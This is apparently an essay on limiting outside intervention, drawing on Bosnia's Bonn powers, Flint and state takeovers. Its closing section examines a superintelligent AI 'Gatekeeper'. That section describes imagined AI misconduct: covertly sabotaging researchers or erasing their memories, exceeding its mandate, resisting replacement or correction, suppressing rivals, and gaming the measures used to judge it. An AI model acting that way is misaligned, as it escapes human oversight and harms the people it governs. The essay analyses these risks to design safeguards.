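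Courts can be as fast as a single government. The International Court of Justice took one day to issue its order in the LaGrand case. Judges are also used to hearing the other side and explaining their decisions, both of which help catch false alarms. But courts usually have to wait for someone to bring a case, they have no inspectors of their own, and few judges could assess a mirror bacterium without expert help.

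A panel that includes members of the affected community can draw on local knowledge and may find it easier to win cooperation. It may also be slower, and one of its members could warn the sponsor. Much depends on who represents the community, since a judge or scientist from the country is more likely to be independent than a minister whose government funds the laboratory. Giving that representative a single vote is safer than giving them a veto. Even a member the government picks does not always side with it. The judge Myanmar chose for its case in The Hague, a German law professor, voted for the order to protect the Rohingya.

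A drafter can assign different steps to different decision-makers. A judge on call could order a short freeze within hours, and a mixed panel could decide whether to renew it. A larger body should decide whether to destroy a facility, because nobody can reverse the destruction.

### Consent in advance

The community could also agree to intervention before any crisis. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane doubted their earlier proposal for a coalition of democracies because they feared that Russia and China would see it as a hostile alliance and stop cooperating on other problems. They proposed instead that a democratic government choose a group of states and authorise them to intervene if, for example, a violent coup overthrew it. A legitimate government could cancel the agreement at any time, but people who had seized power could not. The Security Council could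 annul it with nine votes and no veto.

Only violence could trigger outside intervention. Buchanan and Keohane exclude "creeping authoritarianism" because outsiders could not tell clearly whether an elected government was damaging democracy or carrying it out. The limit is sensible, but it leaves out many cases in which domestic institutions decay slowly.

A reply in Ethics & International Affairs (2011) pointed out that nearly all the major humanitarian crises since the Cold War had occurred in undemocratic countries, whose governments could not have signed such an agreement. Dangerous projects would present the same difficulty, since a government that plans to build a weapon has little reason to invite inspectors.

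African states gave a broader form of advance consent in the African Union's founding treaty, which lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In December 2015, as killings spread in Burundi, the Union's Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 and gave the government 96 hours to accept it. Burundi refused, and African leaders decided the next month not to send troops without its agreement. Advance consent had given the Union legal authority to intervene, but its leaders still had to be willing to do so by force.

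Consent may work better for inspections, which need fewer soldiers and cause less resentment. The agreement should require long notice before a state can withdraw. If a dangerous project takes a year and a state can withdraw on three months' notice, the state can end the inspections and finish the project unobserved.

### Why outside rule can do lasting damage

An intervention can remove a danger and still leave a community less able to govern itself. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), Mill argued that people develop the habits that sustain free institutions while they struggle to establish them. If foreigners win their freedom for them, he wrote, it will have "nothing real, nothing permanent", and a general or group of conspirators will soon take it away.

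Mill allowed exceptions to non-intervention for self-defence, for a long civil war that neither side can win, and for a people whose rulers already have foreign help. He also denied national rights to peoples he called "barbarians". Mill worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India, so this denial excused his employer's rule. An outside authority that decides which communities are fit for self-government is likely to be similarly biased.

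In *The Moral Standing of States*, the philosopher Michael Walzer (1980) defends a version of Mill's position that relies less on character and more on what foreigners can know. He argues that outsiders understand too little of another country's history and loyalties to judge whether its government suits it, so they should presume a "fit" between the country and its government unless its absence is obvious.

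Walzer's main example is Nicaragua. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the dictator Anastasio Somoza in September 1978 and won a second in the summer of 1979. Between the campaigns, they negotiated with other opponents of the regime and had to make commitments about how they would govern. Walzer argues that if a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, it would have cut this bargaining short and helped to choose the new regime.

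The same can happen on a smaller scale. A minister who expects outsiders to find every dangerous laboratory has less reason to pay for inspectors, and voters have less reason to blame him if he doesn't. After several interventions, the country may be worse at stopping dangerous projects than it was before the first.

Some statistical evidence supports Mill's warning. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten's *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) compared countries where foreigners had replaced the government with similar countries where they had not. These interventions generally did not make democracy more likely. The exceptions were mostly places with favourable conditions, such as relative wealth, where the interveners had also built democratic institutions. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies after the Second World War, so a long occupation does not always weaken a country.

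Walzer's critics, including David Luban, object that people under a tyrant are not governing themselves, so outsiders who remove him take nothing from them. Walzer answers that the right to rebel belongs to the tyrant's subjects, who may judge a revolt too dangerous or not want one. Foreigners who invade make that choice for them. He drops the presumption that a government fits its people when it massacres, enslaves or expels them in large numbers, and he also allows help for a nation fighting for its independence.

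This reply is persuasive when the dispute is about what kind of constitution a country should have, but much weaker when a dictator is secretly building something that could kill everyone. His subjects have not accepted that risk, because they do not know about it, and they cannot govern themselves if it kills them. Mill's principle also would not protect the project if it threatened other countries, because he accepted war to avert "an obviously impending wrong". The objection therefore gives outsiders a good reason to stop the project but no reason to run the country afterwards.

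### Bosnia's High Representative

Bosnia and Herzegovina has had an outside authority since the Dayton peace agreement ended its war in 1995. The agreement created a High Representative, a foreign official who oversees its civilian provisions. At first the High Representative could only persuade. But armed groups were still terrorising parts of the country, and wartime leaders were preventing refugees from going home.

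*Travails of the European Raj* (Knaus and Martin 2003) describes how the High Representative in Bosnia gained the power to impose laws and dismiss officials. In 1997 the governments supervising the peace authorised action against broadcasts that incited violence, and peacekeepers seized the transmitters of Bosnian Serb television. Encouraged by this success, the governments met in Bonn that December and granted the High Representative what became known as the Bonn powers.

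The High Representative used the powers 31 times in 1998. The office issued 54 decisions in 2001 and 153 in 2002. By then it had dismissed more than a hundred people, none of whom could appeal to an independent body. Its reasons for intervening, which began with incitement to violence, had grown to include corruption, tax collection, and weights and measures.

Two of Knaus and Martin's cases show how far the office had moved from emergencies. In 1999 it removed Mile Marčeta, the elected Serb mayor of Drvar, who had campaigned for refugees to return. Croat extremists had beaten him badly the year before, and the office said his injuries and continuing threats kept him from doing his job. In 2002 the office made all judges and prosecutors resign and reapply, after a complaints system had led to only six dismissals. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, objected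 that this removed judges with life tenure without proof of misconduct.

Some Bosnian politicians came to rely on the High Representative to make decisions for them. An alliance of non-nationalist parties made gains in the November 2000 election. The High Representative imposed ten laws the next day, and important members of the alliance said they would join a government only if he took charge of the most controversial policies. This would let them hold office without answering for unpopular decisions, much as Mill would have predicted.

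Defenders of the powers could point to achievements. The office introduced common licence plates that did not reveal whether a driver came from Serb, Croat or Bosniak territory, and people began to travel more freely. It also imposed property laws that helped refugees reclaim their homes. By 2004 about a million people had returned, roughly half of those the war had displaced.

Paddy Ashdown, the British politician who held the post from 2002 to 2006, thought outsiders had been wrong to put elections ahead of the rule of law. In *What I Learned in Bosnia*, he says that holding so many elections slowed the fight against organised crime and corruption. Perry (2003) replied to Knaus and Martin in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj* that the lack of protest against imposed laws and dismissals suggested that most Bosnians tacitly agreed with these measures.

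However, silence is weak evidence of consent. According to Knaus and Martin, when the office suspended ten judges in May 2002, hardly any of the judges' colleagues dared to object. The office kept dismissing officials in large numbers. *Bosnia limits neocolonial rule*, from the Belfer Center, criticises Ashdown for removing 60 elected politicians in a single day.

Later High Representatives used the powers less often. In 2008 the supervising governments set five objectives and two conditions for closing the office, but no date. The office was still open in 2025, when a Bosnian court convicted Milorad Dodik of defying the High Representative's decisions. Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, the country's Serb-majority half, lost his post.

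At the end of October 2026, Bosnia still had no permanent High Representative because the United States and the European Union could not agree on who should hold the office, according to DTT-NET's *Bosnia still without high representative amid USA and EU dispute* (2026). An American diplomat, Louis Crishock, was in charge temporarily. He warned the United Nations that policies pursued from Republika Srpska could lead to the country's de facto dissolution, as Sarajevo Times' *Crishock in UN Report* (2026) describes. His reason, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Izvještaj Ureda visokog predstavnika u BiH*, is that Republika Srpska's authorities are bypassing state institutions and setting up parallel ones.

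Yet both the United States and the European Union say they want to close the office. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, confirmed this in Sarajevo, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026).

Supporters of the office can cite the threat from Republika Srpska as proof that Bosnia still needs it. Critics can answer that after almost 29 years of the Bonn powers, Bosnia still cannot manage without them. The evidence cannot settle this dispute, because the war and the Dayton constitution, which gives each of the three main groups ways to block decisions, would have made Bosnia hard to govern in any case. It is much clearer how the powers grew. They began as a remedy for specific threats to the peace, and no independent body could stop the office from using them for other purposes.

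### School districts and Flint

American states have taken over many local governments, so their results can be compared. Beth Schueler and Joshua Bleiberg's *Evaluating Education Governance* (2022) tracked state takeovers of school districts from the late 1980s to 2016. To measure the effect on learning, it examined the 35 districts taken over between 2011 and 2016, using test scores converted to a common national scale. It compared how scores changed after takeover in these districts with how they changed in districts that had kept local control.

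On average, they found no evidence that takeovers improved test scores. English scores tended to fall in the first few years, while the longer-term effects were less clear. Results varied widely between districts. Massachusetts took over the Lawrence district in 2011, and an earlier study by Schueler, Joshua Goodman and David Deming found large gains in mathematics and modest gains in reading there over the first two years.

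Schueler and Bleiberg also found that poor academic performance predicted a takeover less strongly in districts with larger shares of Black students. This suggests that states applied their threshold unevenly, although finances and other problems may explain part of the difference. Some takeovers also lasted much longer than any emergency. New Jersey took control of Newark's schools in 1995 and did not return it to the local board until 2018.

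The state takeover of Flint, Michigan, did irreversible harm. In 2011 the governor appointed an emergency manager to repair the city's finances and gave the manager the powers of the mayor and council. Michigan's voters repealed the law that allowed such appointments in November 2012. The next month the legislature passed a replacement that included spending, which protected it from another referendum.

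In April 2014, under an emergency manager, Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using the Flint River to save money until a new pipeline was ready. State officials had told the city that it did not yet need to treat the water to prevent corrosion. The river water corroded old pipes and released lead. Residents complained about its colour and smell, and in October General Motors stopped using it because it was corroding engine parts.

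In March 2015 Flint's city council voted 7 to 1 to return to Detroit's water. The emergency manager, Gerald Ambrose, called the vote "incomprehensible" and did not carry it out. The city switched back only in October, after doctors led by Mona Hanna-Attisha showed that the share of young children with elevated lead in their blood had risen from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent. Lead can permanently damage a child's brain. At least 12 people also died in an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease that many researchers link to the change in water source.

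Elected officials might have made the same mistake in 2014. The council had supported the new pipeline, and any city government would have received the state's bad advice about corrosion. A task force appointed by the governor put most of the blame on the state's environmental agency. But by March 2015 the council was ready to correct the mistake and no longer had the power to do so, and people in Flint drank the river water for about seven more months.

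These takeovers lasted for years and gave outsiders general control, so they are poor evidence about the effects of freezing one laboratory for 30 days. A short order leaves the council, the courts and the regulator in place, and officials have little time to become dependent on it. It can even strengthen domestic institutions. The European order that restored Poland's Supreme Court judges did not give anyone in Luxembourg a continuing role in running that court.

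The long cases are still relevant. The Bonn powers show that an authority can widen an initially narrow measure if nobody else controls its scope. Flint shows that an outside authority needs to hear from the people who live with its decisions, because they may notice its mistakes first. This applies even to a short freeze, which could cut power to a freezer containing pathogens or stop a patient's treatment.

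### Getting the powers back

An intervention order should name the project it covers and the acts it forbids. An order to "stop growing this organism at this site" is much safer than a power to regulate biological research. Knaus and Martin want the conditions for using emergency powers to be concrete and verifiable, such as the presence of armed paramilitaries. They would also bar outsiders from acting where a domestic remedy exists. When the harm is irreversible, that bar should apply only if the domestic remedy can work in time.

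The order should expire automatically. The Security Council set up its mission in Kosovo for an initial period of 12 months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Any permanent member can therefore keep the mission in place by vetoing its closure. If the mandate had instead expired after 12 months unless the Council renewed it, a permanent member could have ended the mission by vetoing the renewal.

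A different body from the one that issued the order should decide whether to renew it. American presidents can renew their own national emergencies every year, and the one Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis has lasted more than 45 years. The other body must also be willing to refuse. If it has a 90 per cent chance of renewing an unjustified freeze each month, the freeze has a 28 per cent chance of surviving twelve renewals. If the monthly chance is 50 per cent, the freeze's chance of surviving all twelve is about one in 4,000.

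Compensation for false alarms would help the community and make the authority more careful. In the earlier example, an intervention that cost 10 units to prevent a loss of 100 had a threshold of 10 per cent. Suppose the authority bears 2 units of the cost and the community bears 8. If the authority ignores the community's share, it will act at any probability above 2 per cent. If it has to pay the community 8 units after each false alarm, its threshold rises to about 9 per cent, close to the correct 10 per cent.

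A punishment far larger than the damage would make the authority too cautious. If it were penalised 50 units for each false alarm, it would wait until the probability passed about 35 per cent. Compensation should therefore match the loss, with extra penalties only for officials who lied about the evidence or ignored obvious signs of a mistake. The authority should set aside money for compensation before it acts. *The Preventive Use of Force* recommends holding a state's assets in escrow for this purpose, citing the settlement that ended the Iran hostage crisis in 1981.

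The authority should publish its reasons when it acts, or as soon as publication would no longer help the sponsor. It should state how likely it thought the harm was, why it expected domestic institutions to fail, and which milder measures it rejected. If some evidence must stay secret, an independent reviewer should see it and say publicly whether it supports the decision. The authority should also record forecasts that are specific enough for others to check later, such as a prediction that a laboratory will finish within 40 days rather than a warning of a "grave and growing threat".

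Finally, the order should set a date for returning any powers that outsiders have taken over. If their return depends only on conditions, like those for closing the High Representative's office, anyone who benefits from the arrangement can prolong it by keeping one condition unmet. Because a government that wants to resume a dangerous project could wait for the date, the order can return general powers then and leave only a narrow duty to admit inspectors, with its own expiry date.

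Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports a similar idea for Bosnia. Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords, proposes a last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline.

An authority that stays past its deadline should also face consequences. In Knaus and Martin's account of the Roman republic, a dictator who stayed beyond his six-month limit became an outlaw, and anyone could remove him without fear of prosecution. A modern rule could have much the same effect without violence by voiding any orders issued after the deadline and ending the authority's funding the day it passes.

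## When the outside authority is a superintelligent AI

A few writers have imagined giving the role of outside authority to a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost everything that takes intelligence. It might find and stop a dangerous project in days where a council of states would need weeks, so it could give domestic institutions longer to act. But people would find it much harder to check its judgement or overrule it.

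### The proposals

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a "Gatekeeper", a superintelligent AI whose goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. It would watch for attempts using the least intrusive surveillance it could devise, and might begin by spreading ideas in favour of human self-determination. If some researchers carried on, it could discourage them, then distract them and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of it without their noticing. It would not try to stop people from causing great suffering or even from going extinct.

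Supporters could argue that a Gatekeeper lets people control their own future and protects them from a worse superintelligence. Critics could answer that it would permanently deny people whatever only a superintelligence could provide, which might include the means to spread life beyond the Solar System. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes the result as a world with plenty of helper robots slightly less intelligent than people, but with technological progress "forever stymied".

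The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), had already proposed a temporary guardian, only somewhat more intelligent than people. It would prevent technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its goals, and would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel thinks this guardian would be much easier to build than an AI that keeps its goals while radically improving itself, as the Gatekeeper would have to. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making even the guardian safe would mean solving most of the same problems.

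Rost calls his version "bounded superintelligent authority" and sets five conditions for it. The AI must be far more capable than any person or institution across many areas of government. The other four conditions are the limits described earlier: the AI has authority only in a specified domain, human institutions keep full authority over everything else, they can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and that role must be renewed regularly. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, so the problems he finds would remain even if its designers had succeeded in giving it acceptable goals.

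Very few people have written about when such an AI should intervene. Tegmark puts the Gatekeeper's measures in order but does not say how long to try each one, and Rost's five conditions include no rule on timing. Work on constitutions for a superintelligence is so early that the essay *Time to think about ASI constitutions* leaves the definitions of "superintelligence" and "values" to whoever drafts a constitution.

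### Six requirements

Rost tests the bounded authority against six requirements, drawn mostly from political theory.

| Requirement | Question | Difficulty with a superintelligent AI | Could better design fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | They may be unable to follow its reasoning | No, it needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | It could interfere at will, even if it never did | No, it needs new theory |
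| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower institutions cannot? | It does almost everything better than they do | Possibly |
| Institutional resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Too much depends on a single system | Possibly |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it explain itself and impose consequences? | They may be unable to judge its explanations | Depends on technical progress |
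| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | It has to accept limits that it could overcome | Depends on technical progress |

Rost calls the first four failures structural because they would affect any arrangement that met the five conditions. Several AIs that checked one another might make the system more resilient, and independent reviewers could enforce the mandate's limits.

Rost expects those limits to come under three pressures at once. Legislatures that saw the AI succeed might vote to give it more work. In a crisis, the AI might exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards because the action had worked. The boundaries of the mandate would also be vague, so an AI charged with preventing rival AIs could find a reason to supervise chip factories, universities and power stations. Rost suggests a remedy for each: a constitution that is hard to amend, rules for crises written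 beforehand, and an independent body to settle disputes about the boundaries.

He also argues that checks which fail separately in human institutions would fail together here. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them. With a superintelligent AI, each of these checks requires somebody to judge independently how well the AI is performing, and if nobody can do that, they all fail. Suppose each of three checks misses 20 per cent of abuses. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 per cent of abuses, but if they all depend on the same missing ability, all three could miss as many as 20 per cent.

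One objection is that the result is circular, because requirements taken from democratic theory are bound to condemn a ruler nobody can understand. Rost answers that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), he rates six current arrangements for governing AI. American regulation of medical devices that use AI scores "strong" on accountability, while the use of software to assess defendants before sentencing is "strained", partly because the software is a trade secret. He thinks ordinary administrative law could force the developer to disclose how it works. Disclosure helps much less with the most advanced models, some of which can detect a test and change their behaviour. Rost made all the ratings alone, and acknowledges that his six cases cannot show whether more capable AI or weaker institutions caused the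 problems.

The argument is most convincing where overseers have to follow the AI's reasoning, and less convincing where they only have to check plain facts. Someone who cannot understand a chess program's moves can still see who won, and an inspector who cannot understand a Gatekeeper can still see whether a building is full of computers.

### Sixty days

Suppose a self-governing community lives under a Gatekeeper's protection, and a group there secretly begins to build a rival superintelligence that will be ready in 60 days. Under the formula for the grace period, domestic institutions get those 60 days minus the time the outside authority allows for its own delays.

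| | Human body | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the project | 30 days | 1 day |
| Verifying and deciding | 14 days | 1 day |
| Acting | 10 days | 1 day |
| Left for domestic institutions | 6 days | 57 days |

In 6 days, the police might obtain a warrant. In 57 days, they could investigate, a court could hear the group's objections, and the legislature could pass an emergency law if the existing one was too weak. A more capable AI can therefore defer for longer, provided its estimates are reliable. This argument is an inference from the formula using invented figures, and neither Tegmark nor Rost makes it.

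The AI could also stop the project on day 3, so its speed would not oblige it to wait. A drafter who wanted the longer grace period would have to write it into the mandate.

The 57 days also require the AI to watch people closely, because otherwise it could not detect a secret project within a day. With monthly inspections instead, detection could take 30 days, leaving 28 for domestic institutions. A community could reasonably prefer more privacy and a shorter grace period.

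It could also use the AI only to raise the alarm. If the AI detected the project in a day but people still took 14 days to verify it and 10 to act, 35 days would remain. That is 29 more than without the AI, and the AI would not need the power to sabotage anything. Rost points out that an American court set a similar limit in 2016, when it let sentencing software inform judges but not decide for them. He doubts that the limit would work with a superintelligence, because people would have little basis for rejecting its advice. Still, even if people followed its advice too readily, they could remove it more easily than an AI that controlled the machinery.

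### Jumps, concealment and early completion

The calculation treats progress as steady, but a research project can advance suddenly. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day of a breakthrough that immediately completes the rival AI. Over 57 days, the chance of a breakthrough is about 44 per cent. To keep it below 5 per cent, the superintelligent AI would have to halt the work within 5 days. If the daily chance were 0.1 per cent, it could let the work continue for 51 days. How long it can safely wait depends heavily on a small probability that even a superintelligence may find hard to estimate.

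Mistakes about timing matter more if nobody can stop the rival after it is finished. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several later opportunities, such as withholding resources from a superintelligence or switching it off, and finds none promising, because a superintelligence could work around human obstacles. A Gatekeeper would be a stronger opponent than people and would have a head start. But the struggle could be disastrous, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an AI can make as many copies of itself as the available computers allow. The rule should therefore set the point of no return before the first working version runs. If that is day 50, the grace period falls to 47 days.

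The group might not need to finish building a superintelligence. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), people could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country. The Gatekeeper's mandate covers rival superintelligences, so it might still be waiting for day 60 when the group overthrows the government that was supposed to stop the group.

Goertzel expects concealment to be little trouble for his guardian, which he compares to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison is reassuring on the first day, when the group has only its own intelligence to rely on. By day 40, the group's unfinished AI may be able to help it hide. If detection took 50 days, domestic institutions would have only 8 days left to act.

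### An interest in having no rivals

A Gatekeeper would be judging its own potential competitors. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this applies to an AI struggling against others of similar strength, and that his guardian would have no equals. But it would have no equals partly because he gives it the goal of staying superior. An AI with that goal has a reason to stop any project that could produce a rival, whether or not the project endangers people.

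The promised handover has the same weakness. Somebody has to build the more intelligent successor, and until then the guardian decides which new technologies are threats. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that an AI with a strong goal of self-preservation might urgently act against people if it knew a new version would replace it, even if it wasn't sure it would succeed.

People should guard against the possibility of this conflict of interest, although intelligence alone would not create it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that an AI may resist human intervention without hating people, because an interruption would keep it from its objective. An AI with a different objective could do better by cooperating. A friendly manner therefore proves little, and people would need evidence from the AI's behaviour and the controls around it.

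*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of an AI without rivals. It draws on economic models of predatory government, in which a ruler who dominates a whole population acquires an "encompassing interest" in its affairs. On this model, even a greedy and misaligned superintelligence would spare humanity from catastrophe if it were patient enough. This gives people's welfare some protection, but it gives the AI no reason to tolerate a competitor, and the AI would have more to lose to one as its gains from its position grew.

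An AI could act early without breaking the rule on grace periods. If it reported that the rival would be ready in 10 days instead of 60, the formula would cut the grace period from 57 days to 7.

### Can people check its forecasts?

Rost separates two obstacles to understanding an AI's reasoning. People may lack the tools to inspect it, which engineers might fix, or they may be unable to follow it even with full access. In the second case, they might still judge the AI by its record. But Rost argues that the AI's interventions change events, so nobody knows what would otherwise have happened, and that the AI may be able to influence the measures people use to judge it. Knowing what would have happened is especially hard with prevention, because stopping the project on day 59 removes the only direct test of whether it would have finished on day 60.

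People could instead test the AI's forecasts on projects that nobody plans to stop, such as the completion dates of ordinary chip factories. Suppose it gets 100 forecasts right in a row. An AI with a 3 per cent error rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing that, so the record cannot rule out occasional mistakes. The record is even weaker evidence of honesty about rivals, since the AI has nothing to gain by lying about a factory.

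A second superintelligence could check the first. Rost thinks any workable scheme would probably need several AIs, and *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) discusses a network of AIs that police one another. But the Gatekeeper exists to prevent a second superintelligence, so people would have to build the two together and exempt both from the ban. The two might make the same errors if their developers trained them in similar ways. They might also share an interest in keeping out a third.

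A better approach is to rely as little as possible on the forecast. The AI makes at least three claims: that the project exists, that it is dangerous and that it will be ready on day 60. The first is the easiest to check, because inspectors with an address can count the computers, read the electricity meter and question the staff. If domestic law already bans unlicensed data centres above a certain size, the police can close the site without deciding whether to believe the other two claims.

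The inspectors should collect this evidence themselves, because a superintelligence could probably break into government networks and alter records. They could analyse it with "Tool AI", the website Keep The Future Human's term for systems that people can control, such as capable but narrow ones. These systems would not reproduce the Gatekeeper's whole forecast, but they might find an error in part of it.

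### Telling domestic institutions first

None of the steps Tegmark lists for the Gatekeeper involves telling the police. The Gatekeeper could influence or sabotage researchers without the community's institutions noticing. This is unobtrusive, but it bypasses self-government completely, and people cannot appeal against the intervention if they don't know it happened.

The AI could make domestic institutions much more effective by telling them about projects in time to act. In the earlier example, they had about a 50 per cent chance of stopping a project, partly because they had only a 70 per cent chance of learning about it in time. If the AI always told them in time, their chance of stopping it would rise to 72 per cent.

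The AI's speed also makes a leak less dangerous. Suppose it notifies the police on day 2, someone warns the group, and the group doubles its pace. The remaining 58 days of work would take 29, which leaves 28 days before the AI has to act. If the government sponsors the project, the AI should notify an independent court or another body named in the mandate, so that somebody in the community has a chance to stop the project.

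### Limits agreed in advance

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people will find it difficult to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it would follow them. A list of forbidden acts is therefore unsafe, because legislators would probably overlook some harmful ones, such as selectively erasing scientists' memories. A short list of permitted acts, such as notifying named officials, publishing evidence and cutting the power to a specified site, is safer because it excludes harmful acts that nobody has imagined, though it may also exclude the best remedy.

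Goertzel would forbid his guardian AI from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This test is a flawed limit on intervention because the AI itself would have to predict what the majority would think, and because a majority of humanity might not object to the mistreatment of one small community.

Research on robots offers a more practical model. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) considers when a supervisor should take over from a machine that is still learning. If the supervisor acts too late, the dangerous contact has already happened, but if the supervisor acts too early, the machine learns little about the limits of its competence. Similarly, a community will learn little about how to stop a dangerous project if a Gatekeeper always rescues it on the first day. The paper recommends reporting what triggers a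 takeover, who has authority to respond and how quickly they can act. A Gatekeeper's mandate should state the same three things.

### A freeze and a default

Whatever it forecasts, the AI should normally freeze a project before destroying anything. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that people intervene in an AI's work only exceptionally, and in a way that lets the AI resume. The same principle can protect people when an AI intervenes in their work. If the AI cuts the power to the computers on day 3 and the alarm turns out to be false, the group has lost some time, but nobody can restore memories that the AI has erased.

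A freeze also removes most of the risk from sudden progress, so domestic institutions could take longer than 57 days. It would not stop researchers from thinking or affect a second site that the AI had missed. Any use of force should end once the threat has gone, as in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues.

The AI should need human authorisation for anything harsher, and the mandate must specify what happens if nobody answers. An AI that wants to act can gain by blocking the request if silence counts as permission, and the group building the rival can gain by blocking it if silence counts as refusal. The safest default is probably for silence to permit only a freeze. After 30 days without an answer, the AI would have to ask a larger body, such as the legislature, and the freeze would continue until somebody replied.

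The people who authorise the AI's interventions should not all come from the organisation that built it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build a generally capable AI could become a world government in practice, because its governing board would by default have the final say over the AI's constitution. If that board alone could authorise interventions, it could use the Gatekeeper against its competitors.

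All these rules depend on the AI obeying them. Rost considers three ways this could happen. Its designers could give it a genuine commitment to accepting limits, but nobody knows how to guarantee that. They could build constraints that no intelligence can escape, but nobody has demonstrated such constraints on a superintelligence. Or the AI could be too weak to escape, but then it would not be the superintelligence the proposal requires. He leaves open a fourth possibility, that the AI concludes it should accept correction because its work depends on human trust. Until there is good evidence for one of these, the alarm-only arrangement is the better choice because it keeps more than half of the additional time and gives the AI much less power to misuse.

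### Why atrocities need a different clock

Waiting until the last safe day makes sense only if the project does no harm before then. Suppose instead that a militia in the protected community kills 100 people a day for 60 days. A human authority with 54 days of delays would save 600 people. An AI with 3 days of delays could save 5,700, but if it also waited 57 days for domestic institutions to act, it would save nobody.

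A faster authority should therefore act sooner against a massacre, even though it can wait longer before stopping an unfinished AI. An authority that reaches a massacre on day 40 can still protect 2,000 people, but one that reaches the rival AI a day after its completion may achieve nothing. The rule for stopping the AI therefore needs a wide margin for error, which matters less in a massacre than starting quickly.

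Tegmark's Gatekeeper would ignore the massacre. In his "Protector God" scenario, the AI secretly looks after people but lets some preventable suffering happen so that they do not notice the AI. Neither would satisfy a community that knew its AI could stop the killing. Its people would demand help, and if the AI succeeded, its mandate would grow in the way Rost describes. A community that wants such protection should decide so before any crisis, and set a separate threshold and a grace period measured in hours.
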